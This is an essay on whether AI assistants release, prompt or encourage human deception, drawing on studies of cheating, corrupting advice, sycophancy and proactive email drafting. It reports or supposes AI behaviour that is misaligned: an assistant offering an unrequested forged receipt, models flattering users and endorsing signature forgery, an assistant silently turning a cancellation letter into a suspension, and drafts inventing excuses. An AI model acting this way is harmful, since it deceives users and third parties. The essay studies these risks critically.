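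Insurance claims have a similar problem, with an earlier starting date. Allianz UK reported a 300% rise in claims with doctored images, videos or documents between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Insurers benefit from publicity that deters fraud, and they catch more fraud when they look for it. The dates are more interesting than the percentage because most of that period came before ordinary people had good AI image generators. People were already using simple editing apps to add dents to photos of their cars, so a later rise in AI-made dents could reflect a change of tools rather than more fraud.

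With refunds, AI tools may do more to let people act on a willingness to deceive that they already had. Suppose a customer regrets buying a $20 mug, and the shop refunds broken items if she sends a photograph. Before image generators, she could have smashed the mug or learned to edit a crack into the picture, but either was a lot of trouble for $20. Now she can type a sentence to get a fake photograph and keep the mug intact. Shops know how many refunds they pay, but they would need to ask for a random sample of the broken mugs back to estimate how many customers had lied.

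In job applications, using AI is easy to confuse with using it to deceive. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to personnel departments, found in late 2024 that 39% of candidates had used AI when applying. Most of them could have used it for honest help with wording. In another Gartner survey of 3,000 candidates, 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them. This is deception, but it was possible before AI tools spread, and without an earlier survey we can't tell whether it has become more common.

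The best evidence from outside education concerns people paid for small online tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. Nobody had told these workers not to use one, so it is unclear how many meant to deceive. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. Estimated use fell from about 30% to about 15%.

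Workers who stopped when pasting became harder had been using AI because it was easy, which is how release works. Those who kept using it after being asked to write the text themselves were deceiving by any definition, because they handed in AI's text as their own. The result should worry researchers who pay for survey answers to learn what people think.

### Bans, outages and randomised access

To measure the effect of availability, researchers need some people to have the tool and others not, for reasons unrelated to their honesty. An interruption in access can create this difference, as when Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people there began using software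 that bypasses such blocks.

The study measured productivity, but the same comparison would work for deception in essays or expense claims. An unexpected outage the night before a deadline would show how many students depend on a chatbot at that moment. It wouldn't show what they would have done if chatbots had never existed, because by now they may have forgotten how to find an essay mill, or never learned to write the essay. A long ban would give a better idea of that, but the people most determined to cheat would also be the most likely to evade it.

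Staggered access has become less useful for measuring the effect of having AI. If a university gave a paid assistant to half of its departments this year and the rest next year, the students still waiting would have free chatbots on their phones. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of a better tool provided by the university, rather than the effect of having any AI tool. That is still worth knowing, since an official licence may lead students to think that more uses are allowed.

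In one randomised experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better than the rest during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. The teachers permitted the tool, so using it was not deceptive, but the experiment shows that students will rely on a chatbot even when doing so lowers their marks.

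*The GPT Surprise* (2024) comes closer to a test of cheating. Researchers offered a GPT-4 chat to some of the students in a very large free coding class and found no sign that anyone had pasted exam questions into it. But the exam gave no grade, so the students had little reason to cheat, and they knew staff could read their conversations, so they had good reason not to cheat there. The result suggests that people don't cheat just because a tool is open, but the study didn't test whether they would cheat for a grade.

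The placement tests remain the best natural experiment on deception, because both supervision and the usefulness of AI vary in them. Colleges decide who takes the test at home, so students are not randomly assigned. This could explain the results only if students at home differed from the others in a way that affected only word problems and only from late 2022.

### Keeping quiet about the machine

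A person who lets others believe she wrote something without AI, when she knows they would care, deceives them by silence. This kind of deception could not have existed before AI tools did. The closest older practice is ghostwriting, where one person writes what another signs.

Whether ghostwriting is deceptive depends on what the audience assumes. People expect a senator to have a speechwriter, so the senator misleads nobody by reading out someone else's words. Wedding guests assume the best man wrote his own speech, and he knows they do, so he deceives them if he secretly had it written for him. The same is true of concealed AI use. Readers' assumptions about AI are changing quickly, and a message that would have misled them about its origin in 2023 may mislead nobody by 2028.

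Few people ever hired a ghostwriter for a letter of condolence, because a ghostwriter costs money, needs a few days and knows the secret. A chatbot is free and immediate, and using one avoids the embarrassment of asking another person. It seems very likely that more people now hide the help they had with their writing, because most of those who hide a chatbot's help would previously have done their own writing.

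People who don't disclose their AI use have a motive beyond laziness. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, let 491 British participants spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of people who had counted small pictures in a grid. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had used a language model for every grid, although the rules allowed them to use one. Participants were also harsher on people who said they had used no AI than on people whose records showed they had used none. People may therefore be penalized for admitting they used AI, and may not be believed when they truthfully say they didn't.

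Rules also affect how much deception there is. When a university asks students to sign a declaration that they used no AI, those who used it and would otherwise have said nothing make a false statement if they sign. Dagtekin and Erkalkan point out that some false declarations come from honest confusion about what counts. A school district in Laguna Beach, California, instead has students use an add-on to state how much AI help they had with each assignment, and Toppo reports that surveys suggest they mostly do so truthfully. If so, the district has reduced deception without necessarily reducing AI use, a change that no measure of AI-written text would detect.

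### Which of the four cases the data can detect

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated school surveys | Substitution, if copying falls as AI use rises; changed willingness, if cheating without AI rises too | Release and prompting, which look the same in the answers |
| Time and accuracy on ALEKS | Release and prompting together, as growth beyond older shortcuts | Which of the two it was, and how much of the practice broke a rule |
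| University misconduct cases | A change of method among those caught | All four cases, unless detection and rules stay the same |
| Company figures on receipts and claims | A change of method among those caught | All four cases |
| Making AI harder to use in paid tasks | Release | Whether the workers had cheated in other ways before |
| Ratings of how serious AI cheating is | Changed willingness, if researchers repeat them with the same people | Whether anyone acts on the ratings |

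The table has no row for prompting because none of these sources records what people intended before they opened the tool. The MIT researcher Justin Reich complains that designers of AI tutors put a button for careful teaching "directly next to the 'Do everything for me' button". The ALEKS data would look the same whether students went to a chatbot intending to have it do everything or noticed that option only when they got stuck.

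## When the assistant suggests the deception

An assistant can propose a deception in the middle of an innocent conversation, unlike a button marked "Do everything for me", which the user has to press. Suppose the employee with the lost receipt asks her assistant how to claim for a $48 lunch without one, expecting to hear about a form. It replies that people often recreate a receipt when the purchase was genuine, and attaches a finished picture of a forged receipt that she hadn't asked for.

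If she reads the reply, the chance that forging a receipt comes to mind (q) rises to 1, and the effort (k) falls to a click. Her moral discomfort (m) may also fall, because the reply implies that other people forge receipts and gives her an excuse to do the same. She would get no such hint or excuse from an image generator with an empty text box.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* explains its experiment on AI agents with a classroom story that also applies to people. Some students can pass an assignment only by matching an answer key that they know is wrong. A classmate at their table remarks, "I just copied the key's answer. Everyone does it with these broken keys." With this remark, the classmate discloses the act, describes the technique and justifies it. In a second room, the same classmate sits at the table but says nothing, so any extra copying in the first room must come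 from the remark rather than the classmate's presence. An assistant that could forge a receipt but doesn't mention it is like the quiet classmate.

### Opportunity and inducement in law

American courts have worked on a similar distinction for almost a century, because undercover police sometimes propose the crimes they then arrest people for. A defendant can plead entrapment if the government induced him to commit a crime he wasn't already disposed to commit. The Supreme Court first recognised this defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), during Prohibition. An agent posing as a tourist visited Sorrells at home, reminisced about the war they had both served in, and kept asking for liquor until Sorrells went out and got him some.

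The best-known statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958). A government informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informer asked for help getting drugs, Sherman seemed reluctant, and the informer persisted until Sherman gave in. Sherman already had two drug convictions, according to Quimbee's *Sherman v. United States*, a summary for law students. One, for selling, dated back nine years, and the other, for possession, five. The Court still overturned his new conviction, because offences that old didn't show he was ready to sell when the informer approached him.

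The US Supreme Court wrote that officials who "merely afford opportunities or facilities" for a crime have not entrapped anyone. For entrapment, the crime must be "the product of the creative activity" of those officials. Later cases allowed officials to do a good deal. NCJRS (1991), the US Justice Department's reference service, summarises two of them. In *Russell* (1973), the Court decided that an agent who supplied an ingredient for making an illegal drug had not entrapped the maker. In *Hampton* (1976), it held that only people with no predisposition to commit the crime can use the entrapment defence.

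So the outcome depends on the defendant's state of mind before the government first contacted him, as *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) made explicit. Government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months in the name of invented organisations before he ordered child pornography by post. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he was disposed to do so before the first letter. His eventual willingness did not count against him if the letters had produced it. The dissenters pointed out that he had accepted the first offers to sell him anything illegal.

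Release and changed willingness fit this scheme easily. If the employee already wanted to fake a receipt and lacked only the skill, her assistant gave her a facility. If it weakened a standard she would otherwise have kept, it induced her. Prompting is harder to place. Someone who would have been willing to deceive but had never thought of it agrees at once, and courts usually treat quick agreement as a sign of predisposition. Yet the idea came entirely from the other party, which seems to be what "creative activity" describes.

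A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994). An undercover customs agent proposed money laundering to an orthodontist and his business partner, who had failed at international banking. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority, accepted that they had been willing but held that predisposition also requires a person to be in a position to commit the crime without the government's help. A real criminal was unlikely to have sought them out. On that reading, some cases of release would also count as entrapment.

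Critics have attacked the predisposition test since it began. In *Sorrells*, Justice Owen Roberts wanted courts to look at what the police had done rather than at the character of the accused, and Justice Felix Frankfurter argued the same in *Sherman*. Under the majority's test, whether a police trick is lawful can depend on whether its target has a criminal record. Willingness is also a matter of degree. Many people who would refuse to forge a receipt for $48 might do it for $4,800, so an agent who raises the offer far enough can find a "predisposition" in almost anyone. Critics would instead ask whether the police used methods likely to tempt an ordinary law-abiding person, but a judge would then have to guess how such a person would behave.

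The employee could not plead entrapment by her assistant, since the defence covers only inducement by the government. But researchers, like courts in entrapment cases, need to find out whether a person was already disposed to do what was suggested. A court has one defendant and must infer his disposition from his record and his hesitation, while an experimenter can withhold the suggestion from a randomly chosen group and see how many lie anyway.

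### Advice written to corrupt

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this with the die-roll task. They first paid 367 people to write advice for someone about to do the task. Half of the writers could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and the other half if their reader reported a six. The advice had to be at least 50 words long and could not mention the writer's bonus.

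The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on these texts to produce both kinds of advice. They discarded incoherent or unclear texts, whether written by people or the model, and kept 20 of each type.

A new group of 1,817 people each reported a die roll worth between 50p and £3, and one in ten, chosen at random, were paid. One of the nine groups in the experiment got no advice. The other eight read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by a person or by GPT-J, and only some were told which of the two had written it. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, and the table gives the averages for the other groups.

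| Who wrote the advice | Did readers know? | After honest advice | After corrupting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No | 4.00 | 4.59 |
| GPT-J | Yes | 4.07 | 4.61 |
| A person | No | 3.92 | 4.58 |
| A person | Yes | 3.87 | 4.58 |

Corrupting advice raised the average reported roll by about 0.6, whether GPT-J or a person wrote it. People who received it took about 44% of what they could have gained by lying, compared with 19% for people who received no advice. False reports of a six also appear to have increased. Without advice, 20.7% of people reported a six, which implies that about 5% of those who rolled something else lied to claim one. When people received corrupting advice but weren't told who wrote it, that implied rate was 19% for GPT-J's advice and 27% for a person's, a difference that could be due to chance.

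GPT-J's honest advice had no detectable effect, perhaps because people who intended to tell the truth didn't need it and others were unwilling to hear it. The result resembles the failure of the Ten Commandments experiment, but the estimate is so imprecise that the advice could have removed over half of the overstatement without a detectable effect.

Telling people that a machine had written the advice made no difference either. This was a mild test of disclosure, because Leib and colleagues had told the other readers that there was an even chance the author was an AI. Those readers guessed the author correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. The result still suggests that an "AI-generated" label would not have protected the employee from her assistant's reply.

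The corrupting advice most likely gave people a reason to think that lying was all right, rather than just reminding them that they could lie. Honest advice urging people not to lie about a die roll also reminds them that they can, yet it didn't increase lying. Its moral appeal could, however, have cancelled out the effect of the reminder.

People's own ratings are consistent with that. Among those who knew the source, readers of corrupting advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable than readers of honest advice did (41 against 28 on a scale of 100) and more common (76 against 67). But Leib and colleagues asked for the ratings after the die roll, and someone who has just lied has a motive to call lying justifiable. The belief that over-reporting is common may have mattered less, since Abeler and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about how often others claimed the high payoff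 did not change their own reports. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) adds some evidence on another excuse, that a charity benefits.

Blaming the adviser seems to have played a small part. On a scale where 0 meant "I am fully responsible" and 50 meant an equal split, people rated themselves at 28 on average, and they blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one.

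The experiment measures how corrupting advice affects people who receive it, not what assistants do to their users. The writers of this advice were paid to produce a lie, the researchers filtered out texts that failed to encourage one, and everyone in those conditions had to read the advice. In these respects it was more like the informer's requests to Sherman than like an offhand remark. However, the effect did not depend on paying writers only for sixes. In a further set of conditions, writers earned whatever their reader earned, and reports rose to similar levels, though the rise fell just short of statistical significance in one of the four.

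### Answers on display

Participants in that experiment could not avoid the advice, so it provides little evidence about suggestions that people are free to ask for or ignore. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) compared unavoidable and optional advice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

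Participants in the fourth experiment could request the model's answer to each question, while in the fifth it appeared automatically. In both experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often they declined to answer.

| How the AI's answer arrived | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
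| On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Answers that appeared automatically had the same effect as answers people asked for. This is less surprising given that people who had to ask did so for an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake. Nearly everyone saw the AI's answers in both experiments. The results therefore reflect the effect of seeing an answer more than the effect of having a tool that could provide one.

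Following the AI's advice could have been sensible delegation, because participants didn't know it was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice's inaccuracy rules this out, but someone whose assistant is usually right has a reason to answer that she lacked before she saw its reply. Nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is reliable. The studies do show that people failed to discount the bad advice. Without money at stake, they were right 9% of the time with AI and 28% without it, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct ones.

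Passing on a wrong answer in good faith isn't deception. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants' confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available and no money was at stake, so most of them probably believed what they wrote. The result still matters because admitting that one doesn't know is often the honest alternative to making something up. Suppose an expenses form asks for the names of everyone at a lunch, and the employee has forgotten one. On her own, she would leave a gap. If her assistant fills it with a plausible name and she assumes the name came from her calendar, she has made a mistake. If she suspects that the assistant guessed and submits the form anyway, she is vouching for something she doesn't know to be true, like the man who vouched for the bridge.

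### Flattery with and without consequences

Assistants also often approve of what their users have done or plan to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, which included lying about when documents were sent and copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

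Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. On seven-point scales, those who got approval rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make changes. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

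These figures compare approval with criticism. There was no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell whether approval stopped people from apologising or criticism persuaded them to.

An experiment with real money and a group that got no advice weakly supports the second possibility. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT's advice supported what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing. The average pledge was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking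 to a person and £30.40 without advice.

None of these differences was statistically significant. There could still be a moderate effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a £10 fall after talking to ChatGPT to a £1 rise. Maier and colleagues also cite work by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did. Still, one might have expected an adviser that people rated so highly to influence them more.

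Part of the reason seems to be that ChatGPT went along with the people it was advising. When asked to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The amount people said beforehand that they would give strongly predicted what they gave after the conversation.

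### Suggestions inside the sentence

A writing assistant puts its suggestions directly into people's text, whereas advice leaves them to act on it or not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used a model that the researchers had set to argue for one side. It showed continuations of their sentences in grey, which they could accept word by word.

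People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this, since the fastest writers followed the assistant most. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences shifted towards the assistant's position.

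The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. When the suggestions contradicted a writer's own opinion, only 30% of writers found them unbalanced.

Self-perception theory, one of several explanations Jakesch and colleagues offer, is relevant to honesty. It holds that people with no firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. An employee who keeps accepting an assistant's small embellishments to her accounts of events might conclude that she doesn't mind them.

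*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, found the same effect on more contentious topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. This fits the die-roll experiment, where disclosure also failed.

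A user can even send a draft that carries out a decision they haven't made. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 people managed an imaginary investment, decided to withdraw from it and told an assistant to write a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the change. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel.

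The other 34 said they now preferred suspension, but so did 43% of the people whose assistant had written the letter they asked for. Many participants, then, were not very attached to cancelling. Yang asked participants about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, and so can't tell whether they noticed the switch. They rated the assistant that made the switch as no pushier than the obedient one.

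If an AI assistant drafted an expense claim containing the words "original receipt attached", some employees would presumably submit it without noticing them. An accountant who discovered that the receipt was a picture would consider the statement a lie, but those employees weren't trying to deceive anyone. A count of false statements in AI-drafted documents would therefore include some that nobody intended.

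### Why some suggestions work and others don't

These experiments conflict less than their headlines do. One difference is that the AI gave people an answer to film questions they couldn't answer themselves, whereas the donors already had everything they needed to choose an amount and had already named one. On this account, the employee's assistant should influence her more when she is stuck than when she has already decided to ask the restaurant for a copy.

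A suggestion's effect also depends on whether following it benefits the person. In the die-roll experiment, corrupting advice gave people permission to take money, while following honest advice meant leaving it, and only the corrupting advice had a clear effect. Approval after a quarrel likewise spares people an awkward apology. Suggestions to deceive usually offer something people already want, such as getting their $48 back.

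The studies also differed in who chose the direction of the suggestion. Leib and colleagues paid people to push readers towards a six, and Jakesch and colleagues had to insert hidden instructions throughout the text to stop their model from drifting towards the writer's own opinion. Nobody told ChatGPT which way to push the donors, and it mostly went along with them. An ordinary assistant may therefore be more likely to endorse a forgery its user has hinted at than to talk a reluctant user into one. Its suggestions would then release or prompt deception much more often than they changed anyone's willingness to deceive.

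People in the die-roll experiment lied for real, if small, payments, which counts against the explanation that suggestions change what people say but not what they do when money is involved. The donation study isn't much like that experiment, because people who keep more of a prize instead of giving it to charity have deceived no one. It provides evidence about the power of advice but not about dishonesty.

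### After the suggestion has gone

None of these studies shows that a suggestion to deceive makes people more willing to deceive later. Leib and colleagues collected one die roll from each person, just after the person received the advice. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions as soon as the conversation ended, and only about one quarrel. A person who felt entitled not to apologise to her sister may not have changed her view of apologies in general.

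The writing experiments come closest to testing whether an assistant's influence lasts, because people answered the survey after the assistant had stopped making suggestions. But they answered only minutes later, and they were giving opinions about public issues rather than deciding whether to lie.

There is better evidence that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI and then without it, and they went on making the AI's errors when working alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and changed their answer on 33% of the trials in which an AI disagreed. Their own judgements became more biased as they worked with it.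 The people in these studies were trying to get the right answer and thought the AI would help them find it. Someone who forges a receipt on an assistant's suggestion knows it is a forgery, so there is no reason to assume the habit would carry over in the same way.

The simplest way to test whether the effect lasts would be to invite the die-rollers back a week later and have them roll again without advice. If half of the 0.6-point rise remained, researchers would need about 380 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only a tenth remained, they would need about 9,500.

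If people who had read corrupting advice lied more when they returned, the advice might have lowered their standards, or it might only have taught them that they could lie without getting caught. Students in Zurich lied more on their second visit even though nobody had advised them to. The returning participants should therefore face a different temptation, such as the sender–receiver game. The option of lying is obvious to everyone in that game, so it wouldn't matter who still remembered the idea from the week before. If the people who had read corrupting advice sent more false messages than the others, the most likely reason would be that their standards had fallen.

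## What this implies for assistants that make suggestions unasked

In most of those experiments, researchers decided what the assistant would suggest. In commercial products, software reads a person's email and calendar and guesses what she might want next. Companies call these assistants proactive because they offer a draft, an option or an action before the user asks. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) names several that were attracting attention in October 2026, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet.

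Siegler thinks proactive assistants solve a "blank page" problem, in which people can ask for anything but can't think what to ask for. OpenAI's Fidji Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, made a similar case for an earlier product, Pulse, which would help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". In the earlier formula, q is the chance that an option comes to mind, and companies build these features to raise it. People welcome a suggestion to switch to a cheaper internet contract, but the same feature could also suggest an excuse.

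### From the inbox to the draft

A proactive feature needs data on which to base its suggestions. Gmail's Suggested Replies use the incoming email and, according to Google's help page, match the tone and style of the user's past emails. They can also draw on files in Google Drive, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's new tools help you reply smarter and schedule faster* (2025). OpenAI's dots can read far more. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

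In Gmail, an incoming email triggers the suggestion. Dots also look for things to do between conversations by reviewing connected apps and running scheduled checks. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that this research is read-only. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes receiving notifications without typing anything after setting up the feature.

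Next, a language model writes one or more candidate suggestions. Xie and Qi describe this step in unusual detail for RED-REC, a prototype for people who are bored with their social media feed. After someone scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. If she taps it, the model summarizes what her feed mostly contains and writes three or four options, such as "Less food". It generates at most one follow-up question, and then RED-REC gradually mixes new posts into the feed.

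Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested the RED-REC prototype with 28 people. Those who used it typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 73 for people who had to start a chatbot conversation themselves. RED-REC also offered a text box, so at least half of its users chose not to write anything. Xie and Qi call the user an editor rather than an author. That seems harmless for a feed of travel photographs, but when the options are sentences in an email, the model rather than the user comes up with the email's claims.

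A system with several candidate suggestions must also decide which to show first. An obvious way is to rank them by how likely the user is to accept each one, because a company can easily record what people accept. OpenAI says that dots keep learning from user feedback and that Pulse remembers it for next time.

Finally, the user sees a draft and acts on it. In Gmail, she taps a suggested reply, edits it if she likes, and taps Send, so she can reply in two taps without typing.

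### A meeting that may not have happened

Suppose a client emails a project manager one morning to ask whether Thursday's delivery is still on. The manager means to check but forgets. When she reopens the email that afternoon, she finds that her AI assistant has drafted a reply: "Sorry for the slow reply, I was in a meeting. Yes, Thursday still works."

Nobody told the assistant why she was late. It may have copied the excuse while imitating the style of her past emails, where she had used it a dozen times and usually meant it. It may have found a meeting on her calendar from two to three, which fell within the delay but didn't cause it. Or it may have completed the apology with a common excuse. The claim about Thursday could also be a guess, but she has an obvious reason to check that one.

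So far, no person has decided to deceive the client. That remains true if the manager sends the draft without noticing the excuse. If she notices it, knows she forgot, and sends it anyway, she deceives the client. The assistant prompted that deception unless she would have written the same excuse herself.

Ranking drafts by how often people accept them could make such drafts more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the meeting excuse is true for 30% of the people who see it. If half of those people accept the draft and 22% of the others do, its overall acceptance rate is about 30%. A draft that apologises without giving a reason is accepted 20% of the time, so the system ranks the meeting excuse first, even though about half of the people who accept it were not in a meeting.

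If people had accepted the excuse only when it was true, its acceptance rate would have been 15% and the plain draft would have ranked first. The excuse ranks first because people are willing to use it even when it is false. Each time the manager sends it, she also adds another example to the past emails that the assistant imitates. This is a risk of the method, but no public evidence shows that Google or OpenAI ranks drafts this way or that their assistants often invent meetings.

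### Estimating the extra deception

There seems to be no published measurement of how often assistants volunteer deceptive drafts. We can still work out what someone would need to measure:

extra deceptions = suggestions shown × share deceptive × share accepted × share that would not have happened otherwise

A draft counts as deceptive here if it says something the user knows is false. It counts as accepted only if she notices the falsehood and sends the draft anyway. All the numbers in the table are invented. The central values give 50,000 extra deceptions a day, and the last column shows how that total changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

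| Input | Central value | Range | Extra deceptions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown each day | 100 million | 90–110 million | 45,000–55,000 |
| Share deceptive | 1% | 0.01–5% | 500–250,000 |
| Share accepted | 20% | 5–40% | 12,500–100,000 |
| Share that would not have happened otherwise | 25% | 5–80% | 10,000–160,000 |

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the total, so the input we know least precisely matters most. That input is the share of drafts that are deceptive, and the high end of its range is 500 times the low end. A company can count the suggestions it shows and the ones people accept. It could also estimate the deceptive share by testing its assistant on made-up inboxes, where the testers have decided why each reply is late but haven't told the assistant.

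The test would need to be large, because even if none of 1,000 drafts contained an invented reason, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At the scale in the table, that would mean 300,000 such drafts a day.

Company records can't supply the last input, because they don't show what the manager would have written without the draft. For the same reason, they can't show whether honest drafts prevent lies that people would otherwise have told. If butler lies made up about 2% of the messages behind these 100 million suggestions, as they did in the instant-messaging study by Hancock and colleagues, people would have told 2 million such lies on their own. If honest drafts replaced only one in 20 of them, they would prevent 100,000 lies a day, twice as many as drafting adds in the central estimate. We therefore don't know whether proactive drafting increases or reduces this kind of deception.

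### Drafts that don't guess

The simplest improvement is for the assistant not to invent facts about its user. "Sorry for the slow reply. Yes, Thursday still works" is a good apology, and the assistant can write the first sentence without knowing anything about the manager's day. Making this kind of apology the default would also help people who send drafts without reading them closely.

A designer might instead allow any reason that the user's records support. That is weaker protection, because her calendar can show that she had a meeting but not that it delayed her. Records also go out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warns that users may get tips for a project they have already completed.

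Some researchers want assistants to infer much more about why people do things. Dawn, a system built at Stanford, watches a person's computer use for several days, infers her motives and proposes actions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's inferences with those of an earlier one on a scale from −3 to 3. Raters found the new method's inferences considerably deeper (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues don't consider the lower accuracy a sacrifice. Such a system might correctly infer that the manager puts off emails that make her anxious, but she probably wouldn't want it to tell her client so. If it guessed wrong, it could make a false statement in her name.

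The assistant could also ask her whether she wants to give a reason, but people who see options tend to choose one rather than type. If it offers "In a meeting", "Travelling" and "Unwell", it is suggesting three excuses instead of one. An open question with a blank space leaves the reason to her, and because answering takes effort, many people will presumably skip it and send the plain apology.

Agentic assistants raise a further problem because they can write many messages from one instruction. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what dots can do on their own. A goal such as "keep my clients happy" resembles the dial that let people in the delegation experiments ask for profit without asking for lies. An instruction such as "tell clients when a delivery is late, and don't give reasons I haven't given you" leaves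 less to interpretation. Users could put such an instruction in OpenAI's Custom Rules, but most won't think to. Specific prohibitions worked better than general ones in the delegation experiments, so OpenAI should probably supply the instruction itself.

Most current products ask for some confirmation. Gmail waits for the user to tap Send, and OpenAI says its ChatGPT agent asks users to confirm high-impact actions, though an excuse in a routine email probably doesn't count as high-impact. Confirmation works only if users read what they are confirming, and in Yang's experiment three-quarters of the people whose assistant had switched their letter sent it anyway.

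An assistant could confirm the message better by picking out the doubtful claim and asking, "This says you were in a meeting. Is that right?" The manager could then correct an excuse she hadn't noticed. But if she clicked yes to a false excuse, a careless mistake would become a deliberate lie. So the question could reduce the number of false statements while increasing the share that are deceptions. Some people would also drop the excuse because they could no longer tell themselves that the assistant had written it.

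A company could measure the drafts' effect by switching them off for randomly chosen users and comparing how often people in each group blamed a meeting for a late reply when their calendars showed none that day. Some would have had meetings they never entered, but random assignment should make those equally common in both groups. If the drafts raised the rate from 2% to 3%, the company would need about 3,800 people in each group, with one late reply each, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Some of the increase could still come from people who had a real meeting but wouldn't otherwise have mentioned it, so the company should follow up with a short anonymous survey.

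It could later switch the drafts off for everyone and check whether people who had used them still invented meetings more often than people who hadn't.

### Whose statement is it?

The rules AI companies publish for their models only partly cover the late reply. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets a very high standard for the model's own honesty. It also lists not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one works for as a standard of a good professional. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead the user, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a question.

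Rules about a model's own honesty don't fit drafts well. If an assistant drafts "I was in a meeting" for a manager to send to a client, the "I" is the manager, so the model isn't making a claim about itself, and the manager claims nothing until she presses Send. Anthropic's rule about third parties fits better because the client is the one who would be misled, but a model can follow it only if it recognises that it doesn't know where the manager was. A rule against stating unverified facts about the user would cover the case more directly than a rule against lying.

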